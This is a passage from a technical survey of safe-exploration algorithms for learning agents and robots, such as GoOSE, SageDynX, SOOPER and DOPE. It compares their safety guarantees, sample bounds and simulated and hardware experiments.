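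GoOSE makes this many measurements only if the planner's proposals require them. A corollary shows that if those proposals depend only on the planner's observations, the agent ends up trying the same decisions as if the planner had been given a fixed safe set at the start. That set contains R̄_ε and lies within R̄₀, the set reachable with exact knowledge of q. GP-UCB therefore keeps its regret guarantee on this set, apart from up to n* extra measurements for safety.

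SafeMDP's proof depends on always measuring the most uncertain expander. Turchetta and colleagues needed a proof that allows any order, so they counted the measurements at each decision separately. After Cβ²γ/ε² measurements at one decision, the interval there is no wider than ε, and GoOSE never measures it again. GoOSE can only measure the |R| decisions in R̄₀, so the total is at most |R| times this number. This bound does not depend on the order of the measurements, so it is the same for a rule that always ranks the least useful target first as for a perfect rule.

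A good ranking rule helps because GoOSE can answer the planner before working through the whole list. In the earlier example where the agent has information that gate 7 is the one to try, the best optimistic route to the goal leads through that gate, so GoOSE measures there first. The theorem still allows for a full batch of measurements at every gate and every safe place behind the gates.

One NeurIPS reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper asked whether the theoretical guarantees reflected GoOSE's greater efficiency. Another wrote that the guarantees were similar to those of earlier work and that the difference was empirical. The paper also describes GoOSE as keeping the worst-case guarantees of existing methods while needing far fewer samples in practice.

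### What GoOSE saves in practice

Turchetta and colleagues first paired GoOSE with GP-UCB and compared it with SafeOpt and StageOpt on functions sampled from a Gaussian process. They used 40 functions of one variable, each on 200 points, and 10 functions of two variables, each on a 25 by 25 grid. GoOSE's average regret fell faster in both cases. The difference was larger with two variables because the safe set has a longer boundary, and SafeOpt and StageOpt measure many points along it that do not help find the maximum.

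In these tests the same function served as reward and constraint, so every point at the edge of the safe set had a reward close to zero. This puts algorithms that measure points at the edge at a disadvantage. GoOSE's advantage might be smaller on problems where the best decisions are near the edge, such as tuning a drone that flies best at settings that are almost too aggressive.

The other tests involved finding a safe path to a given goal. They also included SEO, an algorithm that Wachi, Sui and colleagues had proposed a year earlier in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (2018). SEO also explores selectively, giving priority to unvisited states where the agent would learn much more about the total reward it can achieve.

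Turchetta and colleagues generated 800 grid worlds, 100 for each of eight sizes from 20 by 20 to 90 by 90 tiles. GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer samples than SafeMDP to find its first safe path. They then simulated a Mars rover on terrain data from 16 locations, with four pairs of start and goal at each, or 64 scenarios in all. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the constraint limited it to 25 as a precaution. The results are relative to SafeMDP, which explores everything and takes no account of the goal:

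| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Samples until the first safe path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

SEO required much less travel than GoOSE because it is designed to keep the route short, whereas GoOSE is designed to take few samples. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could also reduce travel if it ranked places far from the agent lower. SEO's computation was slow because it solves two planning problems at every iteration.

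SEO has no guarantee that it will find a safe path to the goal when one exists. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, acknowledge that SEO guarantees safety but not a near-optimal reward. To get both, their new algorithm, SNO-MDP, returns to separate stages, first expanding the safe region and then maximising the reward within it. They also added a rule, ES², that ends the first stage early, and report that it speeds up learning while keeping the probabilistic guarantees on safety and reward.

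The GoOSE experiments differ from the theorem in two ways. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 3, and they certified decisions directly from the Gaussian process intervals, because the speed limit L of an unknown function is hard to estimate. The argument that GoOSE must either certify or rule out every proposal depends on L. Without L, the interval of a decision that the agent cannot measure may never narrow enough for GoOSE to do either, as in Berkenkamp's example. The savings are therefore evidence about a practical version of GoOSE that the proof does not cover.

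### Robots with known dynamics and unknown obstacles

A GoOSE agent chooses from a finite list of decisions, but a car moves through a continuous space and needs room to brake and turn, so it can't safely drive to every safe position. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) extends goal-directed exploration to systems like this. The agent knows its dynamics but not the constraint q, which is negative wherever there is an obstacle. It can measure q only at the states it visits.

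The agent may visit a state only if the state lies on a safe round trip. The trip must start in a region Xₙ where the agent can stay safely indefinitely, remain in the pessimistic safe set throughout, and return to Xₙ within time T. The optimistic version uses the same definition but only requires that u(x) ≥ ε along the way.

The paper counts measurements over the whole run, as in the tighter count for SafeOpt. Since the agent never measures an interval narrower than ε, the number of measurements is at most

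n* = Cβ²γ / ε²,

with β and γ evaluated at n*. This bound does not contain |R|, which would be infinite in a continuous space. The same count works for GoOSE, and lowers its bound to about 7,800 measurements in the earlier example with 200 decisions.

But the bound still allows for full exploration, because γ covers the whole state space. The preceding step of the proof uses the information the agent actually gathers, which can be far less than γ if the task keeps the agent in a small area. The proof then replaces this quantity with γ, since nobody knows in advance where the agent will need to measure.

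To see that this many measurements is enough for full exploration, suppose the agent has stopped because every interval it can safely measure is narrower than ε, but some optimistic round trip still leads outside the region it may visit. The trip must cross the edge of that region, where the lower end l is zero and u is at least ε because the trip is optimistic. The interval there is therefore at least ε wide, which contradicts the assumption that every interval the agent can safely measure is narrower than ε.

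This argument holds only if the robot can get arbitrarily close to the edge and still return. A pendulum that can turn in only one direction cannot do this, because it detects an obstacle ahead too late to avoid it. Cars, wheeled robots and drones generally meet the condition.

In the goal-directed version, the designer supplies a loss ρ, such as the squared distance to a destination. At each step the agent computes two goals, both of them states where it could remain at rest:

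- the optimistic goal, which has the lowest loss of all the states on optimistic round trips;
- the pessimistic goal, which has the lowest loss of all the states it can already visit safely.

If the pessimistic goal is at least as good as the optimistic one, the agent goes there and stops exploring. Otherwise it considers the places it may visit where the interval is at least ε wide, takes a measurement at the one closest to the optimistic goal, and computes both goals again. An agent that only moved towards the pessimistic goal might get stuck behind an obstacle, because it would never measure the constraint to find a way round.

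When the agent stops, it has proved that no state it could still certify as safe would be better than its final choice. That choice therefore meets the guarantee even if the agent has explored little of the space. Only the bound on the stopping time, which is computed in advance, depends on the whole space.

The theorem expresses this bound as an average shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the running time. The agent explores for at most n*(T + T_c), where T_c is the longest it needs to travel between two points of Xₙ. If the loss can never differ by more than ρ̄ between two states, the average shortfall at time τ is at most

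ρ̄ n*(T + T_c) / τ.

The constant in the 1/τ rate includes n*, so the bound still depends on how much there is to explore. With n* = 7,800 and two seconds per measurement, the theorem would allow over four hours of exploration.

SageMPC, the paper's main algorithm, saves time by replanning after each measurement instead of first returning to Xₙ. It must still have a safe route back from its current position. If it cannot reach any informative location from that position and get back in time, it returns to Xₙ and plans from there. This rarely happened in the tests.

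The tests ran a simulated unicycle robot four times on each of ten randomly generated obstacle maps, with β fixed. All versions of the method reached the best safe position in the goal-directed task, and SageMPC was faster than the version that returned after every measurement. Using a limit on how fast q can change to enlarge the safe set made SageMPC faster still.

In three further simulations, SageMPC drove a car that could not turn on the spot:

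- On a map cluttered with small obstacles, the car reached its destination.
- When a large obstacle blocked the way, it had to explore almost the entire area before it found a way round, and took 146 measurements.
- When the destination itself was unsafe, it stopped at the best position it could reach, without exploring the whole area.

The car violated no constraint in any simulation. With the large obstacle, the task itself required nearly full exploration, so a better algorithm could not have avoided much of it. In the third simulation, the same bound applied even though the car needed to explore much less.

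### When a move can go wrong

GoOSE and SageMPC both assume that each action takes the agent where it should. But a rover on sand may skid, and if its certified path runs beside a crater, one skid can destroy it even though every state on the path is safe. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to actions with random outcomes. The agent knows the probability of each outcome but not which states are safe.

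On a finite grid, the S.S. Explorer algorithm adds two conditions to GoOSE's test. A state passes only if some policy leads from it back to the certified set with probability 1 without leaving the states that the agent believes are safe. The agent may take an action only if every possible next state also passes. The algorithm then chooses what to measure much as GoOSE does.

Given confidence intervals from earlier work, the two conditions keep the agent safe and able to return on a finite grid. Shinde and colleagues give no theorem on how much of the grid the agent will certify, how many measurements it will need, or whether it will find a safe path when one exists. Their work therefore extends GoOSE's behaviour to random moves, but not its learning guarantee.

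The version for continuous spaces has weaker guarantees. It doesn't require the agent to have a way back, so the agent can get stuck, and it approximates the spread of safety values after a move with a normal distribution. In some tests, the agent could also lower its safety standard by multiplying β by 0.99 each time it found nothing more to explore, down to a minimum of 1.45. With β = 1.45, a normally distributed safety value falls on the wrong side of its limit about 7% of the time, even for a single state.

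Shinde and colleagues compared S.S. Explorer with a version of GoOSE they had modified to check its intended next state and replan if that state looked unsafe. On the grid, the agent moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally to one side. In the object tests, a simulated robot arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any too far. All the methods could lower β in these tests.

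| Test | Method | Reached the goal safely | Violated the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | Modified GoOSE | 35% | 65% |
| | S.S. Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous space, 425 trials | Modified GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | S.S. Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | S.S. Explorer, lowering β | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Objects, 55 trials | Modified GoOSE | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| | S.S. Explorer, less assumed noise | 81.8% | 3.6% |
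| | S.S. Explorer, more assumed noise | 76.4% | 0% |

The grid tests had no violations in 80 trials, which fits the safety argument, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. In the continuous tests, S.S. Explorer was much safer than GoOSE but still violated the constraint in about one trial in fifteen. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of these failures to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. Lowering β helped the agent reach the goal more often but also led to more violations.

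The method was also tested on a real robot arm that had to push past Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rock and packing foam. The arm reached the goal in both an easy and a hard arrangement without tipping any can beyond the limit. The hardware tests compared the method only with a controller that went straight for the goal and knocked cans over, so they do not show how GoOSE would have done.

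## Continuous systems with unknown dynamics

A SageMPC agent can drive to any place it wants to measure because it knows how the car responds to the controls. An agent that is still learning the dynamics may miss the place it aims for because of errors in its model. Berkenkamp's Algorithm 5 has this problem, and his thesis left open how often such an agent would have to overrule its own proposals. SageDynX (Prajapat and colleagues, September 2025) and SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues, January 2026), both from ETH Zurich, come closest to an answer.

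### Learning from a plan that misses its target

A SageDynX agent knows its constraints, such as the edges of a race track, but does not know how the machine moves. The dynamics are

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) + ηₜ,

where x is the state, u is the control input, f is unknown, and the noise η never exceeds a known bound η̄. The agent learns from one continuous run, and nobody resets the machine along the way.

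The agent starts in a safe region where a backup policy can keep it indefinitely. As in SafeMPC, it carries out a plan only if the plan stays within the limits and ends in the safe region under every f consistent with the data. Among these certified plans, it looks for one that might be informative, meaning that under at least one plausible f the plan passes through a state and input where the interval for f is wide.

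The agent takes an informative measurement whether or not the machine follows the predicted path. If the machine stays close to the path, the agent takes a measurement near the informative place. If it strays far, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way. The model can only be badly wrong where its interval is wide, so the agent has taken an informative measurement there instead.

The proof uses three tolerances:

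- ε_c is how wide an interval must be for a measurement there to count as informative.
- ε_d is the width the plan has to aim for. It is larger than ε_c because the machine may miss the target.
- ε is the safety margin in the final guarantee. The agent is only sure to certify policies that stay at least ε inside the limits.

To connect the first two, suppose every interval along the true path were narrower than ε_c. Then the true path could stray from the planned one by at most D(ε_c + η̄), where

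D = 1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1).

Here H is the number of steps in the plan, and L and L_w limit how fast the dynamics and the interval width can change with the state. Over that distance, the width can fall by at most L_w D(ε_c + η̄). If the agent aims for a width of

ε_d = ε_c + L_w D(ε_c + η̄),

it is therefore certain to take at least one measurement where the interval is at least ε_c wide.

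For example, let L = 1, L_w = 0.5 and H = 5, with no noise. Then D is about 13.2, and an agent that aims for a width of 0.076 is guaranteed to take a measurement where the width is at least 0.01. With H = 20, it would have to aim for a width of 33 for the same guarantee. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends exponentially on the horizon when L is greater than 1.

The final margin ε must be even larger. In the five-step example, ε is about 400 times ε_c, so a margin of 0.1 requires ε_c to be 0.00025. Noise also sets a minimum ε that more data cannot reduce. If each step can add noise of up to 0.001, ε must be at least about 0.38.

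This result weakens the second step of the argument for full exploration, which assumed that the safety check prevents an optimistic agent from collecting the data it needs. It also shows that the agent cannot keep changing targets forever as its model changes, because every plan provides a minimum amount of information, whatever its target. But that information may concern any part of the system, so the proof has to rely on the total information available about the whole domain.

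### Stopping when nothing much better is possible

Prajapat and colleagues first analyse a basic version that ignores the reward. The agent keeps planning towards wide intervals until no certified plan can reach one. Their first theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that this agent never violates a limit and stops after at most n* plans, where n* is the largest number with

n* / (β²γ) ≤ C / ε_c².

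C depends on the noise and the planning horizon. The guarantee is full exploration of policies instead of places. By the time the agent stops, it can certify every policy that keeps the margin ε and is connected, through an unbroken range of such policies, to one it could already certify. The agent may first need a few extra steps to reach the policy's starting state.

SageDynX adds a test that lets the agent stop sooner. The test compares two rewards:

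- The optimistic reward is the most that any policy could earn from any starting state in the safe region, under the most favourable dynamics consistent with the data. The policy has to keep the margin ε under those dynamics.
- The pessimistic reward is the most that a certified policy is sure to earn. To compute it, the agent predicts the reward with its average model and subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty along the path.

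The agent stops once the pessimistic reward is within Kε of the optimistic one, where K is a constant that grows with the horizon. The best policy's reward is at most the optimistic reward, and the certified policy's reward is at least the pessimistic one, so the certified policy falls short of the best by at most Kε.

Suppose a drone has to fly along a straight line. If a certified policy is guaranteed a reward of at least 9.6, no plausible policy could get more than 10, and the allowed gap is 0.5, the drone can stop learning, even if its behavior in a steep dive is still very uncertain. The test does not require small uncertainty everywhere, or even all along the chosen policy's path.

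If the test fails, the agent plans another certified path to an interval at least ε_d wide. The designer can choose any further objective for this plan, such as staying close to the path with the highest optimistic reward. As soon as the agent takes an informative measurement, it updates its model and replans from its current position. It always has a certified way back to the safe region, but it returns only if it can find no informative place within reach. Prajapat and colleagues say this typically does not happen in practice.

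The second theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an agent using this algorithm always has a valid plan, never violates a limit and stops after at most n* plans. The policy it returns earns a reward within Kε of that of the best policy from the set described in the first theorem. The reward covers only a fixed number of steps, but the safety guarantee has no time limit.

### What SageDynX assumes and what its bound counts

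The theorems assume that the backup policy keeps the machine inside the safe region under every plausible f, and that the region may grow as the agent learns but never shrink. They also assume that the agent can steer between any two states in the region within a fixed number of steps.

The second theorem also assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics to within ε_c throughout the safe region, for every permitted input. The theorem needs this assumption because the stopping test may select a policy that starts elsewhere in the region, and the agent must reach that starting point accurately enough to use the policy. In the five-step example with a margin of 0.1, the agent would need to know the dynamics to within 0.00025. If the region grows, the assumption applies to the new part too.

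Like SageMPC's bound, this one does not contain |R| but does contain γ, which here is the information capacity over every state within the limits and every permitted input. Letting a drone fly faster generally raises γ, and therefore the bound, even if fast flight could never earn more reward. SageDynX is therefore not a counterexample to the 2019 claim. This is consistent with Prajapat and colleagues' statement that SageDynX may have to learn the dynamics everywhere in the worst case.

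They also prove a lower bound on the number of samples any such algorithm needs. They consider a system whose next state depends only on the input, x₁ = f(u) + η, with a reward equal to the state and limits too wide to matter. Finding the best input is then the same as finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy measurements. This problem is called a Gaussian process bandit, and its known lower bounds therefore also apply to the control problem.

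For the squared exponential kernel and a system with d state variables, any algorithm needs at least on the order of (1/ε²)(log 1/ε)^(d/2) samples. SageDynX needs at most on the order of (1/ε²)(log 1/ε)^(2d). Prajapat and colleagues describe this as close to optimal, but the difference in the exponent can matter. With d = 4 and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factor is about 21 in the lower bound and about 200,000 in the upper bound. The gap is larger for Matérn kernels.

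The limits never matter in this construction, so an agent with no safety constraint would face the same lower bound. The difficulty comes from not knowing where the maximum is, as in the earlier example where all the gates look alike. The lower bound does not establish whether safety forces an agent to learn more than its task requires. Prajapat and colleagues note that tighter upper bounds may be possible for particular classes of problems.

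### Racing and flying in simulation

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated car following a path around a track and a simulated drone flying a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbances. They measured regret as the distance from an agent that knew the dynamics exactly, and averaged the results over ten runs.

One comparison agent used only its initial data and soon lost accuracy because its model was too uncertain. Another explored before pursuing the task, switching after 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car. SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either agent in both tasks. It strayed from the path at first to gather data, then quickly approached the best possible behaviour.

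Part of the advantage over the two-stage agent comes from the set-up, because that agent ignores the task for 1,000 steps and builds up regret during them. A shorter first stage might have narrowed the gap. Even so, the tests show that an agent can learn enough to follow the path without a separate stage of exploration.

The implementation also departs from the theorem. It checks each plan by simulating it under a limited number of models drawn from the Gaussian process. The formal guarantee requires tighter constraints to account for the models left out of the simulation. Prajapat and colleagues did not tighten the constraints, and instead adjusted the number of models until the constraints held. Computing one sequence of controls for the car took about 32 milliseconds.

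### Handing over to a backup policy

SOOPER learns in episodes and starts each one from a new initial state. It must keep the expected total discounted cost of an episode within a budget d. The designer supplies a backup policy that meets the budget under every model consistent with the initial data. Wendl and colleagues call it a policy prior and obtain it from a simulator or recorded data.

While the agent follows its own policy, it checks before each action a in state s whether

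cost so far + P(s, a) < d,

where P(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the backup policy from then on. If the check fails, the backup policy takes over for the rest of the episode. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has incurred a cost of 12. It may take an action with P = 9, since the total is 21, but an action with P = 14 triggers the switch.

SOOPER simulates the backup policy under its average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty at each step, because finding the worst plausible model for every action would take too much computation. Wendl and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes P an upper bound on the true expected cost.

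The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode stays within the budget in expectation. The proof is by induction, as with SafeMPC. Before each action, the agent checks that it could take the action, switch to the backup policy immediately afterwards and still meet the budget. If the next action fails the check, the backup policy takes over while it can still meet the budget.

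The agent gathers data while following its own uncertified policy until the switch, which weakens the first step of the argument for full exploration.

### A simulated world that ends at the switch

The agent trains its policy in a simulation based on its learned model. The simulation has no safety constraint, but the episode ends wherever the backup policy would take over in reality. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the total reward the backup policy would collect from that point.

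Suppose a car can take a short route that triggers the switch to the backup policy or a longer one that does not. If the backup policy would earn only 3 from the switching point and the longer route earns 5, the agent learns to take the longer route. As with the filter of Oh and colleagues, a proposal is worth only what its replacement earns. The agent therefore has little reason to fall into Berkenkamp's first trap, where it keeps proposing something that the safety rule always interrupts. Wendl and colleagues also tested a version without these early endings. The agent in that version received no signal that its choices were triggering the backup policy, and its costs stayed high.

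Avoiding the second trap requires the agent to try a poor policy when that policy could show that a better one is safe. SOOPER encourages this by adding a bonus at every step, so the agent maximises the total discounted value of

reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand) · σ,

where σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state. The two coefficients come from different parts of the proof. The first pays for exploration in the ordinary sense, and the second pays for making the safety rule less cautious. But both multiply the same σ, so in practice they act as a single bonus.

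### Bounding what the takeovers cost

The main theorem bounds the cumulative regret over N episodes by a constant times

γ^(7/2) √N,

where γ is the information capacity for about N log N measurements. The proof divides the regret of each episode into two parts.

The first part is the reward lost because the safety rule interrupts even the best safe policy while the model is uncertain. Suppose that, with perfect knowledge, the best policy would always keep the total the rule checks at least δ_c below the budget. The rule then interrupts this policy only when its allowance for uncertainty exceeds δ_c. As uncertainty falls, interruptions become less likely and the expected loss shrinks.

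The second part is the ordinary regret of the agent's policy in the simulated world, which has no constraint. Wendl and colleagues bound it with existing results for optimistic agents. They then show that with large enough bonuses, the sum of the two parts is at most a coefficient times the total uncertainty along the path the agent actually follows. An episode with a large shortfall is therefore informative, and the information capacity limits the uncertainty the agent can encounter over all episodes.

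The proof therefore never counts overruled rounds, as the third step of the argument for full exploration assumed it would have to.

One step of the proof requires the backup policy to act at random. Uncertainty about an action triggers the switch before the agent takes it, so the agent may have no data about that action. A backup policy that sometimes takes every possible action provides the missing data, but the resulting bound includes a factor that grows rapidly as the policy becomes less random. For a single action between −1 and 1, and a best policy whose probability density is at most 1, the factor is about 19 if the standard deviation of the backup policy's actions is 1, about 3,700 if it is 0.5, and about 5 × 10¹³ if it is 0.25. A designer would usually want a predictable backup policy, which makes the bound very large.

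The theorem also needs a best policy that stays clear of the budget even in unlucky runs. Wendl and colleagues assume that the best policy's expected cost is below the budget, but they define δ_c as the smallest gap over all possible histories, which is a stronger condition. Suppose the budget is 25 and the best policy costs about 16 in nine runs out of ten and 60 in the tenth, for an average of about 20. In the tenth run, the agent hands over to the backup policy as the total approaches 25, however well it knows the dynamics. The agent therefore keeps losing reward at the same rate, and its regret can grow in proportion to N.

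The power of 7/2 on γ limits the result further. The coefficient in the proof contains β⁶, which grows roughly like γ³, and the limit on total uncertainty contributes another √γ. For the regret to grow more slowly than N, γ has to grow more slowly than N^(1/7). It does for the squared exponential kernel, but for the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, the bound of Srinivas and colleagues allows γ to grow like N^0.29 even in one dimension, which is too fast.

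The factor γ^(7/2) is large even for the squared exponential kernel. A cart with a pole has five variables, counting its control input, so γ grows like (log N)⁶ and γ^(7/2) grows like (log N)²¹, which is above 10¹⁷ after 1,000 episodes. The theorem shows that the average shortfall eventually shrinks to zero, but it does not give a useful estimate of the learning time.

### Whether the bonus asks for more than the task needs

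The agent receives the bonus for reducing uncertainty about the dynamics, whether or not the information helps with the task. A robot that already has a good route could still get a bonus for driving around an unfamiliar corner of the room. ActSafe similarly explores without regard to reward in its first phase.

However, SOOPER weighs the bonus against the reward and does not require the agent to reduce uncertainty to a set tolerance everywhere. If a detour sacrifices 3 units of reward and the two coefficients add up to 50, the detour is worthwhile only while its total uncertainty is above 0.06. If it sacrifices 30 units, the threshold rises to 0.6. The agent therefore learns less about regions where exploring sacrifices more reward, much as GP-UCB neglects regions that cannot contain the maximum. The theorem also rules out spending a fixed share of episodes on such detours, because regret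 would then grow in proportion to N.

In the proof, the coefficient λ_expand includes the factor for the backup policy's randomness and is divided by δ_c. If λ_expand were in the thousands or more, the reward would hardly influence the agent until its uncertainty was very small, so the early episodes would look much like full exploration. A designer cannot calculate λ_expand exactly, because δ_c depends on the best policy and the true dynamics.

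In practice, designers can choose a smaller bonus. Wendl and colleagues varied the bonus in a task where a cart has to swing up a pole. The agent explored too little to expand its safe region when the bonus was small, and explored too much and earned less reward when it was large. An intermediate value gave the lowest regret, though the size of the bonus mattered less as the number of episodes grew.

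The expansion bonus thus does not require full exploration, but the fifth step of the argument still applies to the proof. The proof limits uncertainty only by the information capacity of all states and actions, so the bound can grow when the designer adds safe states that are useless for the task.

### Benchmarks and a real race car

In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They trained backup policies in simulations with slightly wrong dynamics, then let the agents continue learning under the correct ones. The tasks included walking robots and a robot that had to reach a goal among hazards. SOOPER kept its average cost within the budget in every task, and in each task its reward matched or exceeded that of any other method that also stayed within budget.

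One of those methods was SAILR, which Wagener and colleagues published in 2021. SAILR also ends a simulated episode when a backup policy takes over, but its designers have to choose the final reward by hand. Its guarantee for the final policy requires takeovers to become rarer over time, and Wendl and colleagues point out that the SAILR paper gives no conditions under which they will. They also criticise MASE, a 2023 algorithm by Wachi and colleagues, because it relies on an emergency stop that can effectively freeze the system in any state. A car on a bend or a drone in mid-air cannot be stopped this way.

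The backup policy also helps the agent learn the task. In one test, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal a robot had to find. Agents that learned their policy from scratch had not succeeded after 200 episodes, even if they used the policy trained on the larger goal as a backup. SOOPER succeeded when it started from that policy. Part of its efficiency in these experiments therefore comes from the knowledge it starts with.

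The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car with 60 control steps per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting with a backup policy from a simulator. In five training runs with different random seeds, it eventually earned about twice as much reward as the backup policy and met the cost constraint throughout. In five more runs, the car started with a policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving and again improved while meeting the constraint.

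The cost of hitting a tyre in these runs was the car's kinetic energy, so a light touch counted for much less than a crash at full speed. The car may have touched a tyre even when it stayed within the budget.

### How the two guarantees differ

| | SageDynX | SOOPER |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | None; one continuous run | A new start for every episode |
| Constraint | Limits on state and input at every step | Budget on the expected cost of an episode |
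| Noise in the theorem | Bounded | Gaussian |
| Prior knowledge | A safe region with well-known dynamics | A safe backup policy that acts at random |
| Regret | Simple | Cumulative |
| Information capacity covers | All permitted states and inputs | All states and actions |

SageDynX has the stricter constraint and suits machines that cannot be reset. Its theorem also provides a stopping test, so the user knows when the agent has found a good policy. Before then, the theorem limits how badly the agent performs only through the maximum number of plans.

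SOOPER's theorem bounds the total loss during learning, but the agent does not signal when it has finished. The theorem's comparison with the best safe policy also assumes that, from every state, the backup policy incurs no more cost than the best safe policy. Otherwise, the agent approaches only the best policy it can reach by exploring with that backup. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and constraints on individual states as open problems for their approach. SageDynX handles both, but under different assumptions and without a bound on cumulative regret.

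### Exploring until the model and the safe region agree

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) still treat full exploration as the goal. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, they ask how large a region an agent could ever certify as safe. Their "feasible zone" is a set of states and actions from which the agent can stay safe forever. A better model allows a larger zone, and a larger zone provides data for a better model. They define the goal of safe exploration as the equilibrium where neither the zone nor the model can improve further.

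The SEE algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the largest zone that is safe under every outcome the current model allows. It then assumes the agent has measured every state and action in that zone, and removes all predictions that conflict with the data or with a speed limit on the dynamics.

For example, suppose the zone covers positions from 0 to 0.5, and some action takes the agent from 0.5 to 0.3. With a speed limit of 2, the same action at position 0.6 must lead somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. All those positions are in the zone, so if 0.6 satisfies the constraint, the agent can add that position and action to the zone.

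Yang and colleagues prove that the model never becomes less certain and the zone never shrinks. When an iteration changes neither, the agent has reached the equilibrium. With finitely many states and actions, this happens after a finite number of iterations. The final zone may still be smaller than the true one, because the speed limit may not rule out every dangerous outcome beyond the zone's edge.

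The theory assumes that actions have no random effects and that the agent can start from any state. Finding every prediction to remove is NP-hard, so the practical version uses an approximation. In tests on classic control tasks, this version violated no constraints and reached the equilibrium within a few iterations.

Yang and colleagues want the largest possible zone because it gives the agent more opportunities to earn a high reward, but neither step of SEE uses the reward. A delivery robot that had already certified the best route would therefore go on to measure every other safe state and action. SageDynX's stopping test could let the robot stop once it had certified that route.

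## Guarantees for learning that stays local

The proofs for SageDynX and SOOPER both rely on the total uncertainty about the whole domain being limited. To avoid a bound large enough to allow full exploration, a proof must either limit a different quantity or address a problem in which learning everything takes little data. Researchers have found examples of both, but these require stronger assumptions or give weaker guarantees.

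### Linear constraints

In a safe linear bandit, the agent repeatedly picks a decision x from a convex set of d-dimensional vectors, and the reward and the constraint are both linear functions of x. If x₀ is a baseline decision with a known safety margin m, the constraint has the form

q(x) = m + θ · (x − x₀),

where θ consists of d unknown slopes. Once the agent knows these d numbers, it knows the constraint everywhere. It can therefore experiment close to its baseline and still learn about decisions far away.

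Suppose m = 0.2 and θ has length at most 1. Every decision within 0.2 of the baseline is then safe, so the agent can estimate the slopes by measuring a little to either side of x₀ along each axis. Errors in the slopes matter more farther from x₀, so predicting q equally well twice as far away requires slopes that are twice as accurate, which takes four times as many measurements. In ten dimensions, doubling the region's radius would multiply the number of grid points, and therefore the |R| in SafeOpt's bound, by about a thousand.

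Linearity also helps when the best safe decision x* is too close to the limit to certify. Suppose the agent knows q to within e everywhere, and q(x*) = 0. Mixing x* with a share ρ of the baseline gives a true margin of ρm, which the agent can certify if it is at least 2e. With m = 0.2 and e = 0.01, a share of 0.1 is enough, so the agent gets 90% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

After n rounds of exploration the error is on the order of 1/√n, so the total loss over N rounds is at most on the order of n + N/√n. The best choice of n is about N^(2/3), which gives a bound that also grows like N^(2/3) and does not depend on the number of safe decisions.

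*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) lists two earlier algorithms for convex problems with unknown linear constraints. To come within ε of the optimum, one needs on the order of d³/ε³ measurements and the other d²/ε⁴. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, both need about a million measurements, ignoring constant factors.

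This guarantee requires the constraint to be linear. Suppose it contains an extra term −0.25r², where r is the distance from the baseline. At r = 0.2 this term lowers q by only 0.01, but at r = 1 it lowers q by 0.25, which is more than the margin. The term cancels out of slope estimates that use measurements on opposite sides of the baseline, so the agent could certify a distant decision that is unsafe.

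### Short lists of states

Constrained MDPs allow similar mixing, even if the dynamics are nonlinear. If the agent chooses randomly between two policies before each episode, its expected cost is the average of their costs, weighted by the probability of choosing each. Suppose the budget is 5, the baseline policy costs 1 and the best policy costs 5. Running the baseline in one episode out of four lowers the expected cost to 4, which leaves 1 unit of the budget to cover uncertainty.

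*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee of this kind for problems with finitely many states and actions. It assumes a known baseline policy whose expected cost is below the budget by a margin m. Bura and colleagues point out that work on safe linear bandits makes a similar assumption.

DOPE counts how often it has tried each action in each state at each step of an episode, and uses these counts to compute confidence intervals for the transition probabilities, costs and rewards. Before each episode, it solves a linear program that jointly picks a policy and the most favourable plausible model. The program increases the cost of rarely tried actions so that the chosen policy is safe despite the uncertainty. It also gives these actions a bonus, which is larger when m is small, so that this caution doesn't stop exploration.

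The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that every policy meets the budget in expectation and that the regret over K episodes is at most of the order of

S H³ √(AK) / m,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. At first the uncertainty is so large that the program may have no solution, so the agent runs the baseline policy for a number of episodes of the order of S²AH⁴/m².

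S and A appear in the bound because the proof adds up the agent's uncertainty over all its visits. Uncertainty about an action falls as 1/√n after n tries. If the agent tries one action in one state 10,000 times, the uncertainties sum to about 200. If it spreads those tries evenly over 42 combinations of state and action, they sum to about 1,300. The bound must also hold for the even spread, in which the agent visits everything. DOPE can neglect states that have no chance of leading to a better policy, but adding such states still raises the bound.

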